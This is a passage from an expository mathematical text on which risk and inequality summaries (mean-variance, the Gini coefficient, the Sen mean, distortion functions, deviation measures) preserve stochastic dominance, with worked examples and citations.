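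| Best return per unit invested | Mean-variance | Monotone mean-variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 208% | 208% |
| 1.10 | 136% | 184% |
| 1.50 | 25% | 184% |
| 3.00 | 6% | 184% |

An investor can reasonably buy less of an asset after it improves, because a smaller holding can then provide the same gain with less risk. But the mean-variance investor buys almost none of the asset once its best return is very high.

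The monotone score preserves the order only weakly, because raising a payout above the cap has no effect. Wang and colleagues object that an investor could then be indifferent between two options when one strictly dominates the other. In their strict version, the investor chooses a minimum weight for extra money in each state, so that the score always rises when a payout does. If these weights differ between states, the score depends on more than the distribution and is not a summary. If they all equal a constant c between 0 and 1, the score becomes

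c × mean + (1 − c) × monotone score with λ/(1 − c) in place of λ.

For the coin that pays x on heads and nothing on tails, with λ = 1 and c = 1/2, the three scores are:

| Prize x | Mean minus variance | Monotone version | Strictly monotone version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 | −20 | 0.25 | 2.56 |

Blavatskyy's *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* (2010) applies the absolute semideviation to utilities instead of payouts. A lottery's score is its expected utility minus ρ times the absolute semideviation of its utility, where ρ is between −1 and 1. An increasing utility function preserves dominance, so the proof for semideviations covers every ρ from 0 to 1.

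The order is also preserved when ρ is negative, so that spread raises the score. The average shortfall below the mean equals the average excess above it, so changing the sign of every utility leaves the absolute semideviation unchanged. Applying the original proof to the lotteries with their signs changed shows that the mean *plus* the absolute semideviation preserves the order.

The model can accommodate the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that conflicts with expected utility. But it cannot explain why most of Birnbaum and Navarrete's students chose dominated gambles, because its score depends only on the distribution, so splitting an outcome does not change it.

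## Does the Gini coefficient preserve the order, alone or combined with the mean?

The Gini coefficient, the best-known measure of income inequality, does not preserve the order, whether we treat a higher or a lower coefficient as better. But the mean multiplied by one minus the coefficient strictly preserves it. This product is the expected value of the smaller of two independent draws from the lottery.

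### The half mean difference and the Gini coefficient

Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the same lottery. The *half mean difference* is half the expected gap between them:

Γ = ½ E|X − X′|.

The *Gini coefficient*, named after the statistician Corrado Gini, is this amount divided by the mean:

G = Γ/μ.

*Higher-order Gini indices* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2025) defines the Gini coefficient only for lotteries that never pay less than 0 and have a positive mean. For these lotteries, the coefficient is at least 0 and less than 1.

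Two draws from lottery B (1 or 3 with equal chance) differ by 2 half the time and are otherwise equal, so the expected gap is 1, Γ is 1/2 and G is 1/4. Both measures are 0 for A (a sure 1) and C (a sure 3). Some authors use "Gini mean difference" for the full expected gap and others for half of it.

The half mean difference also has a formula in terms of the distribution function. The gap between two numbers is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. A threshold t separates two independent draws with probability 2F(t)(1 − F(t)), so

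Γ = ∫ F(t)(1 − F(t)) dt.

The same formulas measure inequality between people and uncertainty about one outcome. Γ is half the average gap between two independent draws from the lottery, which could be the incomes of two random households or two returns on an investment. According to Le Breton, Serge-Christophe Kolm was the first to see that results on stochastic dominance apply to both finance and income distribution, and Anthony Atkinson made the same connection independently in 1970. Milewska, van der Hofstad and Zwart (2022), in *Two more ways of spelling Gini Coefficient with Applications*, suggest using the Gini coefficient in epidemiology to measure how much more variable case counts are than a simple model predicts.

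### The Lorenz curve

Line people up from poorest to richest. The *Lorenz curve* shows the share of all income that goes to the poorest fraction p:

L(p) = (1/μ) ∫₀ᵖ q(s) ds.

If everyone has the same income, the poorest 30% have 30% of the total, and the curve is a straight diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Otherwise the curve lies below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

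Suppose half of a population earns 1 and the other half earns 3, as in lottery B. The poorer half has a quarter of the income, so the curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/4) and from there to (1, 1). The area under it is 3/8, and the area under the diagonal is 1/2. The Gini coefficient is twice the difference, which is 1/4, as before. According to Muliere (2015), in *Inverse Stochastic dominance, inequality measures and Gini index*, Gini proposed the coefficient in 1914, and a year later Pietra gave the formula for the curve and its link to the coefficient.

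A and C have the same Lorenz curve, the diagonal, although everyone earns three times as much under C.

### An improvement can move the coefficient either way

If one lottery dominates another, its distribution function is lower or equal at every threshold. But F(1 − F) is highest when F is 1/2. Lowering F therefore increases the half mean difference at thresholds where F is above 1/2 and stays there, and reduces it where F is already below 1/2. A, B and C show both effects:

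| | F between 1 and 3 | F(1 − F) between 1 and 3 | Γ | Mean | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

B dominates A and has a higher coefficient, but C dominates B and has a lower one. So none of G, −G, Γ and −Γ preserves the order.

In terms of incomes, suppose everyone in a country earns 1, and people gradually move to jobs that pay 3. When a fraction p has moved, the coefficient is

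G = 2p(1 − p)/(1 + 2p).

The Gini coefficient rises to about 0.27 when 37% of people have moved, then falls back to 0. Every move makes someone better off and no one worse off, so each new distribution dominates the one before it.

Whether a raise increases the coefficient depends on who gets it. The half mean difference is a weighted average of quantiles, with negative weights below the median:

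Γ = ∫₀¹ (2p − 1) q(p) dp.

If a small gain to people at rank p raises the mean by ε, it changes Γ by (2p − 1)ε and G by about (2p − 1 − G)ε/μ. The coefficient therefore rises if the people who gain are above rank (1 + G)/2 and falls if they are below it. When G is 0.4, this cut-off is the 70th percentile.

For example, suppose five people earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The table shows the effect of three different raises.

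| Change | Mean | G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.40 |
| The poorest person goes from 10 to 20 | 42 | 0.34 |
| The second-richest goes from 40 to 50 | 42 | 0.40 |
| The richest goes from 100 to 150 | 50 | 0.48 |

All three raises produce a distribution that strictly dominates the original. The second leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged because the second-richest person occupies ranks 0.6 to 0.8, and the midpoint of that range is the cut-off.

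### The expected smaller of two draws

Combining the half mean difference with the mean solves the problem. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them:

min(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − |x − y|/2.

Taking the expectation over two independent draws gives

E[min(X, X′)] = μ − Γ = μ(1 − G).

The mean of the smaller of two independent draws strictly preserves the order. The smaller draw exceeds a threshold t exactly when both draws do, which for draws from X has probability P(X > t)². If X dominates Y, then P(X > t)² is at least as high as P(Y > t)² for every t. The smaller of two draws from X therefore dominates the smaller of two draws from Y, and so has at least as high a mean. If X strictly dominates Y, the mean is strictly higher, provided both means are finite.

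The expected smaller draw is 1 for A and 3 for C. For B, the smaller draw is 3 if both draws are 3, which has probability 1/4, and 1 otherwise, so its expectation is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5. The expected smaller draw therefore rises in the order of dominance.

The expected smaller draw is also a case of rank-dependent utility, with u(x) = x and the weighting function W(p) = p². It is a weighted average of quantiles, in which the quantile at level p has weight 2(1 − p). So the worst outcomes count twice as much as they do in the mean, and the best outcomes have almost no weight.

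The expected *larger* of two draws, μ + Γ, strictly preserves the order for a similar reason. The half mean difference, Γ, is half the gap between the expected larger draw and the expected smaller draw. An improvement raises both, so the gap can widen or narrow.

### How much weight the spread can have

We can give the half mean difference less weight by scoring a lottery as μ − λΓ, with λ between 0 and 1. This score is a weighted average of the mean and the expected value of the smaller of two draws. Both strictly preserve the order, so the score does too. With λ above 1, a free ticket that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 can again score below a sure 0. The ticket's Γ equals its absolute semideviation, so this happens for the same values of p as when the semideviation is used in place of Γ.

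The standard deviation has no safe weight because it can be many times the mean when a large gain has a small probability. By contrast, Γ cannot exceed the mean if outcomes are never negative, because the mean minus Γ is the expected value of the smaller of two independent draws.

Cillo and Delquié (2013), in *Mean-Risk Analysis with Enhanced Behavioral Content*, study a wider family of scores, based on a theory of disappointment. In this theory, people compare the payout they receive with every other payout the gamble could have given them. The score is

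μ − ½ E[H(|X − X′|)],

where H(0) = 0 and H gives the penalty for a gap of each size. If H never falls as the gap grows, the score strictly preserves the order exactly when the slope of H is never above 1. Raising a payout widens the gap between it and any lower payout, and if H is steeper than 1, the extra penalty can be larger than the gain in the mean.

The score μ − λΓ is the case H(y) = λy. The case H(y) = λy² is the mean minus λ times the variance, because the variance is half the expected squared gap between two draws. The slope of this penalty, 2λy, exceeds 1 for every gap y larger than 1/(2λ), so subtracting the variance fails to preserve the order when payouts are large, however small λ is.

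The same limit applies to insurance premiums. Mohammed (2026), in *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?*, considers a premium equal to the expected loss plus a multiple of the full mean difference. This premium is never lower for a worse risk if the multiple is at most 1/2, which is the same as a weight of 1 on the half mean difference. A premium based on the standard deviation can be higher for a smaller risk, and it is infinite for losses with a finite mean but an infinite variance.

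The score μ − λΓ has a drawback as a rule for investing. Someone who uses it to divide money between a safe asset and a risky one should put either nothing or as much as possible into the risky one, because doubling the amount invested there doubles both the extra mean return and the half mean difference. Cillo and Delquié find this behaviour too extreme. With some curved penalties H, the investor stays out until the risky asset is good enough, and then puts in more as it improves.

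### Choosing investments by mean and half mean difference

In 1982 the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki proposed using the expected smaller draw to screen investments. If X first- or second-order dominates Y, then

μ_X ≥ μ_Y and μ_X − Γ_X ≥ μ_Y − Γ_Y.

The second inequality holds for second-order dominance because μ − Γ is a weighted average of expected shortfalls:

μ − Γ = ∫₀¹ 2p × (expected shortfall at level p) dp.

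If X second-order dominates Y, X's expected shortfall is at least as high as Y's at every level, so the weighted average is at least as high too.

*Mean-Gini, Portfolio Theory and the Pricing of Risky Assets* (Shalit and Yitzhaki, 1984) compares an asset whose payout is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with one whose payout is uniform between 2 and 4. The second always pays more. But an investor who discards an asset only if another has at least as high a mean and no more spread will keep both, because the second has a higher Γ (1/3 against 1/6) as well as a higher mean. The same happens if the standard deviation is used to measure spread. Yitzhaki's conditions rule out the first asset, because the smaller of two draws from it averages 1/3, compared with 8/3 for the second.

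An investor can apply this test to any list of options by discarding each one that has a rival at least as good on both numbers and better on one. Every strictly dominated option goes, because strict dominance of either order makes the dominating option's expected smaller draw strictly higher. (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved this for second-order dominance.)

But the test can also discard options that nobody should rule out. Suppose one option pays 100 with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing, and another pays 1 for sure. The first has the higher mean (99 against 1) and the higher expected value for the smaller of two draws (98.01 against 1), so the test discards the second. Yet someone who would starve with nothing could sensibly choose the second, and neither option dominates the other, even in the second-order sense.

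This example also contradicts the claim in *The Mean-Gini Efficient Portfolio Frontier* (Shalit and Yitzhaki, 2005) that the two conditions guarantee second-order dominance if the distribution functions cross at most once. The functions here cross exactly once. The 1982 paper gives a correct version, which compares the expected smallest of n draws for every n. In the example, this value first becomes lower for the risky option at n = 459.

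The 2005 paper applies the method to monthly US returns from 1926 to 2001. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, in percent per month, and the third is their difference.

| Asset class | Mean | Γ | Mean minus Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-company stocks | 1.34 | 4.21 | −2.87 |
| Large-company stocks | 1.01 | 2.85 | −1.84 |
| Long-term corporate bonds | 0.49 | 0.98 | −0.49 |
| Long-term government bonds | 0.46 | 1.14 | −0.68 |
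| Intermediate government bonds | 0.44 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Treasury bills | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When the asset classes are compared one at a time, only long-term government bonds fail the test, because corporate bonds are better on both numbers. Long-term government bonds can still be worth holding in a portfolio, where how an asset moves with the others also matters. Shalit and Yitzhaki looked for the portfolio with the lowest Γ at each mean return, without allowing short sales. Some of these portfolios contained five of the six asset classes, while portfolios chosen by variance contained at most four.

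If returns are normal, Γ is the standard deviation divided by √π, so minimising one also minimises the other.

*A test for second order stochastic dominance* (1993) uses the same comparison to test for dominance in data from two unknown distributions, comparing each distribution's mean minus half its mean difference. Because the inequality is necessary but not sufficient for dominance, a clear violation is evidence against dominance, but satisfying the inequality does not establish it.

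### Sen's measure of welfare

μ(1 − G) is the expected value of the lower of two incomes picked at random from a population. Aaberge, Havnes and Mogstad (2014), in *A Theory for Ranking Distribution Functions*, credit Amartya Sen with introducing it as a measure of social welfare in 1974. Sen returned to the subject in *Real National Income* (1976). The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls μ(1 − G) the "Sen mean" and treats it as average income adjusted for inequality.

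The five people who earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 have a mean income of 40 and a Sen mean of 24. On this measure, their incomes are as good as if everyone had 24, so inequality costs them the equivalent of 16 each. Each of the three raises in the earlier example increases the Sen mean, to 27.6, 25.2 and 26 respectively, although their effects on the Gini coefficient differ.

The Sen mean gives each person's income a weight that depends only on their income rank. With five people, the weights from poorest to richest are 9/25, 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25, so an extra dollar for the poorest person counts nine times as much as one for the richest.

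Utilitarians have criticised the Gini coefficient for this reason. If social welfare is average utility, the value of raising someone's income from 30 to 35 does not depend on what other people earn. In the Sen mean, however, the raise has a weight of 5/25 if two of the other four people are poorer and 1/25 if all four are. Muliere answers that Menahem Yaari's dual theory is a better framework for the coefficient because it weights incomes by their rank.

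Yaari's theory and expected utility have different axioms about mixing. Suppose one income distribution is better than another. Under expected utility, it must remain better after we merge each population with the same third population. Under Yaari's axiom, it must remain better after we average each distribution with the same third distribution *rank by rank*, pairing the poorest person in one with the poorest in the other, and so on up the ranks. Both kinds of theory respect dominance, so we cannot use dominance to decide which one is right.

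### The smallest of several draws

Someone more concerned about the worst outcomes can use Sₙ, the expected value of the smallest of n independent draws. S₁ is the mean, S₂ is the Sen mean, and Sₙ falls towards the lowest possible payout as n grows. The smallest draw exceeds t exactly when all n draws do, which has probability P(X > t)ⁿ. By the same proof as for two draws, Sₙ strictly preserves the order whenever it is finite.

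A lottery can have an Sₙ at least as high as another's for every n without first-order dominating it. For lottery B, Sₙ = 1 + 2/2ⁿ, which is 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 for the first four values of n. A sure 2 has Sₙ = 2 for every n, so it is never lower than B on these summaries. But it does not first-order dominate B, because B has a chance of paying 3.

The *extended Gini coefficient* is 1 − Sₙ/μ, and the ordinary coefficient is the case n = 2. David Donaldson and John Weymark proposed this family in 1980, and Yitzhaki developed it separately. For B, the extended coefficient is 3/8 when n = 3 and approaches 1/2 as n grows. It is 0 for A and C at every n, so every coefficient in the family with n ≥ 2 fails in both directions.

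In *The Mean-Gini Efficient Portfolio Frontier*, Shalit and Yitzhaki use n for how cautious an investor is. With short sales allowed and a required mean return of 0.94% a month, raising n from 2 to 8 reduces the share of large-company stocks from 20% to 11% but increases the share of small-company stocks from 19% to 24%. The total share in stocks still falls, from 39% to 35%. Shalit and Yitzhaki had not expected more cautious investors to hold more of the small-company stocks, which are riskier.

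Scarsini and Muliere (1989), in *A note on stochastic dominance and inequality measures*, connect these summaries to a series of successively weaker orders called *inverse stochastic dominance*. The first-degree order compares quantiles at every level, so it is first-order dominance. The second-degree order compares the area under the quantile function up to each level, so it is second-order dominance. Each further degree compares the area under the previous curve, so it ranks more pairs and gives more weight to the lowest outcomes.

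If X dominates Y in the nth-degree order, then Sₖ is at least as high for X as for Y for every k ≥ n − 1. For example, third-degree dominance guarantees that X's Sen mean is at least as high as Y's, but does not guarantee the same for the mean.

Han and colleagues (2025) extend the half mean difference in another way. They take the expected gap between the largest and smallest of n independent draws and divide it by n. As n grows, their measure becomes more sensitive to both tails, while the expected minimum emphasises only the lower tail.

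Their example is household wealth. Since 2010, the ordinary Gini coefficient for China has been close to those for Canada and the United Kingdom, although the richest 1% and the richest 10% have held larger shares of wealth in China. With n = 10, the new coefficient is higher for China than for the other two countries. The new coefficients still don't preserve the order, since they are 0 for A and C and positive for B. But the mean minus w times the new measure of spread does preserve it for any weight w from 0 to 1, because this is again rank-dependent utility with an increasing weighting function.

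### Why economists accept the failure

Economists use the Gini coefficient to describe how people share a total, whatever its size. Multiplying every income by the same number leaves the coefficient unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether we measure incomes in dollars or euros. A rich country and a poor country with the same Lorenz curve also have the same coefficient. A and C have to tie on any index that this scaling leaves unchanged.

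To compare how well off two populations are, economists combine the index with the mean. Aaberge and colleagues write a whole family of welfare measures as

welfare = mean × (1 − inequality).

Atkinson's inequality indices, like the Gini coefficient, don't preserve the order alone but do when combined with the mean in this way. Each index starts with a summary that preserves the order, such as the geometric mean, and measures inequality as the fraction by which that summary is below the ordinary mean. For B, the geometric mean is √3, or about 1.73, so the index is 1 − 1.73/2 = 0.13. It is 0 for both A and C. Multiplying the mean by one minus the index gives the geometric mean again, which preserves the order.

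Multiplying the Lorenz curve by the mean repairs it in a similar way. The result is the *generalised Lorenz curve*, which Anthony Shorrocks made popular in 1983. At p = 1/2 its height is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.5 for C. At p = 1 its height is the mean, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. When incomes improve, the curve never falls at any p. Twice the area under it is the Sen mean. Andreoli (2013), in *Inference for Inverse Stochastic Dominance*, notes that one distribution's generalised Lorenz curve is at least as high as another's everywhere exactly when every social evaluation that favours higher incomes and less inequality ranks the first distribution at least as high as the second.

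The Gini coefficient separates distribution from size, which is useful but makes changes in it easy to misread. If the richest of the five people drops from 100 to 50, the coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.27, even though no one has gained. A change in the coefficient is therefore no evidence of whether the poor have become better or worse off.

Some people think that a raise for the rich alone makes a society worse, perhaps because it gives the rich more power over everyone else. They can consistently treat a higher Gini coefficient as a change for the worse even when no income has fallen. But on their view, income does not fully describe how well off a person is, so dominance between income distributions is not enough to show that one society is better than another.

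### Negative outcomes and means near zero

The Gini coefficient can behave strangely if outcomes can be negative, as with investment returns or the wealth of households in debt. A lottery that pays −2 or 4 with equal chance has a mean of 1 and a half mean difference of 1.5, so its coefficient is 1.5, above the usual maximum. If the mean is close to zero, the coefficient can be enormous and can change sign after a tiny change in payouts:

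| Equal chance of | Mean | Γ | G | Mean minus Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 or 3.1 | 0.05 | 1.525 | 30.5 | −1.475 |
| −3 or 3 | 0 | 1.5 | undefined | −1.5 |
| −3 or 2.9 | −0.05 | 1.475 | −29.5 | −1.525 |

The mean minus the half mean difference is the expected value of the smaller of two draws even when payouts are negative, so it strictly preserves the order for all lotteries with finite means. Shalit and Yitzhaki use Γ without dividing it by the mean, which is the right choice for returns.

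If outcomes are never negative, a small mean causes no problem. An even chance of 0.001 or 0.003 has the same coefficient as B. The coefficient is undefined only when the mean is exactly zero, because everyone then has nothing and the formula gives 0/0. No value assigned to that case would fit all the cases near it, because the coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same tiny income but almost 1 if one person in a million has a tiny income and everyone else has nothing.

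The coefficient is also undefined if the mean is infinite. The expected smaller of two draws can still be finite, but we then have to calculate it directly, because μ and Γ are both infinite. It is 3 for the St Petersburg lottery, and adding 1 to every payout raises it to 4.

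## Can any measure of spread preserve the order?

No measure of spread preserves the order among bounded lotteries unless it gives them all the same value. Some change to a lottery, usually adding a constant or rescaling, leaves its measured spread the same but can make it dominate any other lottery. The proofs are short and cover every such measure, including the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient.

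### Summaries that ignore added constants

A lottery is *bounded* if all its payouts lie between two finite numbers. Suppose a summary S ignores added constants, so that S(X + c) = S(X) for every c, and suppose it also preserves the order. Take any two bounded lotteries X and Y, and choose c large enough that the lowest payout of X + c is at least the highest payout of Y. Then X + c dominates Y, so

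S(X) = S(X + c) ≥ S(Y).

Adding a large enough constant to Y instead gives S(Y) ≥ S(X), so S(X) = S(Y). Since X and Y could be any bounded lotteries, S is constant.

For example, B (1 or 3 with equal chance) and D (a sure 2) are unranked. Adding 1 to D gives a sure 3, which dominates B. Adding 1 to B gives an even chance of 2 or 4, which dominates D. So any order-preserving summary that is unchanged by adding a constant must be equal for B and D, although only B is risky. The same is true if low spread counts as better, because the proof also works with every inequality reversed.

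### Summaries that ignore rescaling

The Gini coefficient stays the same when every payout is multiplied by the same positive number, rather than when the same number is added to every payout. Let S be any measure with this property, so that S(kX) = S(X) for every k > 0. Suppose S preserves the order and each lottery's payouts lie between two positive numbers. Choose k large enough that k times the lowest payout of X is at least the highest payout of Y. Then kX dominates Y, so S(X) = S(kX) ≥ S(Y). Multiplying Y instead gives the opposite inequality, so S again has the same value for all these lotteries. This is the previous proof on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying by k becomes adding log k.

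The lower bound has to be positive because multiplication cannot raise a payout of zero. If payouts can be zero, the probability of a positive payout, P(X > 0), does not change under rescaling and preserves the order, but is not constant. It is 0.1 for a ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and 1 for a ticket that always pays 1.

For non-negative lotteries with finitely many payouts, every order-preserving summary S that is unchanged by rescaling is a nondecreasing function of P(X > 0). If P(X > 0) is positive and at least as high as P(Y > 0), we can multiply X by a constant large enough that its lowest positive payout is at least Y's highest payout. The rescaled lottery exceeds every threshold from 0 up to, but not including, Y's highest payout with probability P(X > 0), so it dominates Y. Since rescaling doesn't change S, S(X) ≥ S(Y). Such a summary could reflect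 the share of people who have an income, but not how income is divided among them.

Negative payouts allow more useful exceptions. The *gain–loss ratio* divides the average gain, E[max(X, 0)], by the average loss, E[max(−X, 0)]. Rescaling the payouts doesn't change it, and it preserves the order because an improvement never lowers the average gain or raises the average loss. If a fund returns −1 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, its ratio is 9. Raising the return from 1 to 11 in a tenth of all cases increases the ratio to 19, although it lowers the Sharpe ratio. But the gain–loss ratio doesn't measure spread, because it compares gains with losses.

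### Sure payments that tie

A more general proof covers both cases. Suppose an order-preserving summary gives every sure payment the same number. A bounded lottery dominates a sure payment of its lowest payout, and a sure payment of its highest payout dominates the lottery. The lottery's number must therefore lie between the numbers for these two sure payments, which are equal, so all three numbers are the same.

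This covers almost everything that statisticians call a measure of spread. In *Parametric measures of variability induced by risk measures*, Bellini, Fadina and colleagues (2020) require only that such a measure depends on nothing but the distribution, is zero for every sure payment, and is multiplied by a fixed power of k when we multiply the payouts by k. The power is 1 for the standard deviation, 2 for the variance and 0 for relative measures.

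Three lotteries illustrate the result for four common measures. Lottery A pays 1 for certain, and lottery C pays 3 for certain. Lottery B dominates A, and C dominates B.

| Measure | What it ignores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Added constants | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Interquartile range, q(3/4) − q(1/4) | Added constants | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Entropy in bits, −Σ p log₂ p | Both, since it uses only the probabilities | 0 | 1 | 0 |
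| Coefficient of variation, σ/μ | Rescaling | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Published remarks on the obstacle tend to be brief. Lando, Arab and Oliveira (2021), in *Transform orders and stochastic monotonicity of statistical functionals*, note that statisticians generally regard summaries that preserve first-order dominance as measures of location, and that inequality measures generally do not preserve it. Lauzier, Lin and Wang (2023), in *Risk sharing, measuring variability, and distortion riskmetrics*, come closest to stating the obstacle in general terms, covering a large family of summaries built from tail probabilities.

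### Unbounded lotteries

The result does not extend to all unbounded lotteries. Let T(X) be the square root of the upper limit, as t grows, of

t² / (2 log(1/P(X > t))),

counting the ratio as zero where P(X > t) = 0. A higher tail probability makes the ratio larger, so T preserves the order. Adding a constant to X makes no difference in the limit, so T also ignores added constants. For a normal lottery, T is exactly the standard deviation.

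T is a poor measure of spread, though. It is zero for every bounded lottery, as the proof requires, and infinite for lotteries whose upper tail is much thicker than a normal distribution's. It also does not depend on the lower tail.

### The distortion-function test

Many summaries have the form

I_h(X) = ∫₀^∞ h(P(X > t)) dt,

where h is a function on the probabilities from 0 to 1, with h(0) = 0. If payouts can be negative, we add the integral of h(P(X > t)) − h(1) over all negative t. The function h is the *distortion function*. If h is increasing, this is rank-dependent utility with u(x) = x. But h can also fall, and it can jump, as *Robust distortion riskmetrics under symmetry, unimodality, and Wasserstein constraints* (2026) notes in its definition.

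I_h preserves the order if and only if h is nondecreasing. If h never falls, raising tail probabilities cannot lower the integral, as with rank-dependent utility. Conversely, a ticket that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing has tail probability p from 0 to 1, so its I_h is h(p). If h(p) were higher than h(q) for some q above p, the ticket with the better chance of winning would have the lower I_h.

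| Summary | h(s) | Preserves the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | s | Yes |
| Lower median | 0 for s up to 1/2, then 1 | Yes |
| Half mean difference, Γ | s(1 − s) | No, h falls after 1/2 |
| Mean minus λΓ, for λ ≥ 0 | s − λs(1 − s) | Only for λ up to 1 |
| Mean distance from the median | The smaller of s and 1 − s | No, h falls after 1/2 |
| Interquartile range | 1 for s above 1/4 and up to 3/4, otherwise 0 | No, h drops after 3/4 |

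In the fourth row, the slope of h is 1 − λ + 2λs. It is lowest at s = 0, where it equals 1 − λ, so h never falls if λ is at most 1.

Adding c to every payout adds c × h(1) to I_h, so a summary in this family ignores added constants exactly when h(1) = 0. Since h also starts at zero, it can then be nondecreasing only if it is zero throughout. This is why measures of variability, as Lauzier and colleagues write, "never have a monotone distortion function".

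We can also run the test on quantiles. I_h is a weighted sum of quantiles, and the equivalent condition in *Extended Gini-type measures of risk and variability* (2017) is that no quantile has a negative weight. Γ fails because its weights are negative below the median. According to the same paper, the condition is essential for a measure of risk but irrelevant for a measure of variability.

To preserve second-order dominance, h must be convex as well as nondecreasing. The mean minus λΓ meets this condition for λ from 0 to 1, but the median does not, because its h is a step function, which is not convex. *Distorted stochastic dominance* (Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti, 2019) states the first- and second-order conditions for functions applied to F instead of the tail probability, so "convex" becomes "concave".

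The standard deviation is not in the family. It is √(p(1 − p)) for the ticket, so h(s) would have to be √(s(1 − s)). For a lottery that pays 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance, this h gives √(2/9) + √(2/9) = 0.94, but the standard deviation is 0.82. The absolute semideviation is not in the family either. It equals Γ for every ticket, so it would have to equal Γ for every lottery, and it does not.

*Characterization, Robustness and Aggregation of Signed Choquet Integrals* (Wang, Wei and Willmot, 2019) characterises the family by *comonotonic additivity*, which means that when two lotteries rise and fall together, the summary of their sum equals the sum of their summaries.

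### How much spread we can subtract from the mean

Subtracting a measure of spread from the mean can still preserve the order, as the semideviations show. The general condition is that the penalty never exceeds the mean minus the lowest payout. *Generalized deviations in risk analysis* (Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin, 2006) introduced this condition as *lower range dominance* and applied it to *deviation measures*, which are positive for every risky lottery and satisfy D(X + Y) ≤ D(X) + D(Y), among other properties.

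They studied it because of its link to *coherent risk measures*, which regulators and banks use to decide how much capital a position needs. Such a measure never rises when payouts rise, falls by c when we add c in cash, scales with the position, and is never higher for two positions combined than the sum of their separate measures. If D satisfies lower range dominance, then D minus the mean is a coherent risk measure. This gives a one-to-one match between such D and the coherent risk measures that exceed minus the mean for every risky lottery.

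For summaries built from tail probabilities, the distortion function determines the largest safe weight λ. The mean minus λI_h has the distortion function s − λh(s), so it preserves the order exactly when h never rises at a rate above 1/λ.

| Measure of spread | Largest weight that preserves the order |
|---|---|
| Half mean difference | 1 |
| Mean distance from the median | 1 |
| Mean distance from the mean | 1/2 |
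| Average of the top 10% minus average of the bottom 10% | 1/10 |
| Interquartile range | None |
| Range (highest payout minus lowest) | None |
| Standard deviation | None |

The third and last rows follow from lower range dominance, because those measures are outside the family. With a weight of 1, the mean minus the mean distance from the median is the expected shortfall at level 1/2, the average of the worst half of outcomes. This is because its distortion function is zero up to s = 1/2 and then rises to 1 with slope 2.

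The interquartile range shows why D(X + Y) ≤ D(X) + D(Y) matters. A quarter of the interquartile range is never more than the mean minus the lowest payout, so it satisfies the inequality in lower range dominance. But subtracting this quarter from the mean can reverse the order. A ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing has an interquartile range of 0 and scores 0.25. If the probability rises to 0.26, the interquartile range becomes 1 and the score falls to 0.01. The interquartile range is not a deviation measure, because it can be zero for each of two risky lotteries and positive for their sum. For example, if two independent tickets each pay 1 with probability 0.2, each has an interquartile range of 0, but at least one pays with probability 0.36, so their sum has an interquartile range of 1.

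In *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, Han and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, any score combining the mean with a deviation measure D must equal the mean minus one of the penalties g(D) described earlier. The score must preserve the order, rise with the mean and fall as D rises, equal the payment when the payment is certain, and rise by c when c is added to every payout. If no multiple of D satisfies lower range dominance, as with the standard deviation, the only score that meets these conditions is the mean itself.

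One of their penalties is

g(D) = D − (1 − e^(−βD))/β.

With β = 1, the penalty is only 0.005 for a deviation of 0.1, but 4.0 for a deviation of 5. An investor who uses it almost ignores small risks and penalizes large ones by nearly their full size. Another option is g(D) = (1 − e^(−βD))/β, which never exceeds 1/β. Both preserve the order, but only the first always rewards diversification, meaning that the average of two lotteries scores at least as high as the average of their scores. Han and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when g is convex.

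A curved penalty makes a score depend on how we group positions. Suppose D is the mean minus the average of the worst half, and the score is the mean minus any amount by which D exceeds 1. A lottery that pays 0 or 2 with equal chance has a mean of 1 and a D of 1, so it scores 1. Two holdings of that same lottery score 2 in total if we assess them separately. Combined, they pay 0 or 4, so the mean and D are both 2, the penalty is 1, and the score is only 1.

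### The convex order

Most measures of spread preserve a different order, the convex order, which ranks lotteries with equal means by risk. These measures include the variance, the standard deviation, the mean distance from the mean, Γ and the range. Bellini and colleagues list the interquartile range as an exception. For example, suppose a lottery pays −1 or 1 with equal chance, so its interquartile range is 2. A second lottery replaces the 1 with a gamble that pays 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, and the −1 with a gamble that pays −4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. Each gamble has the same mean as the payout it replaces, so the second lottery is riskier. But it pays 0 three-quarters of the time, so its interquartile range is 0.

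A summary I_h is always at least as high for the riskier lottery exactly when h is concave. The h for Γ and the h for the mean distance from the median are concave, but the h for the interquartile range is not.

Strict dominance requires different means, and the convex order compares only distributions with equal means, so the two never conflict. Someone choosing among options with the same mean can therefore minimise spread without choosing an option that another strictly dominates.

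Lauzier and colleagues study a problem of this kind, in which several people negotiate their expected returns and then split an uncertain loss. Each person wants to minimise their own chosen measure of spread. If one person uses Γ and another uses the mean distance from the median, every efficient split looks like an insurance contract in which the person using Γ covers the part of the loss above a deductible, up to a limit.

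### The dispersive order

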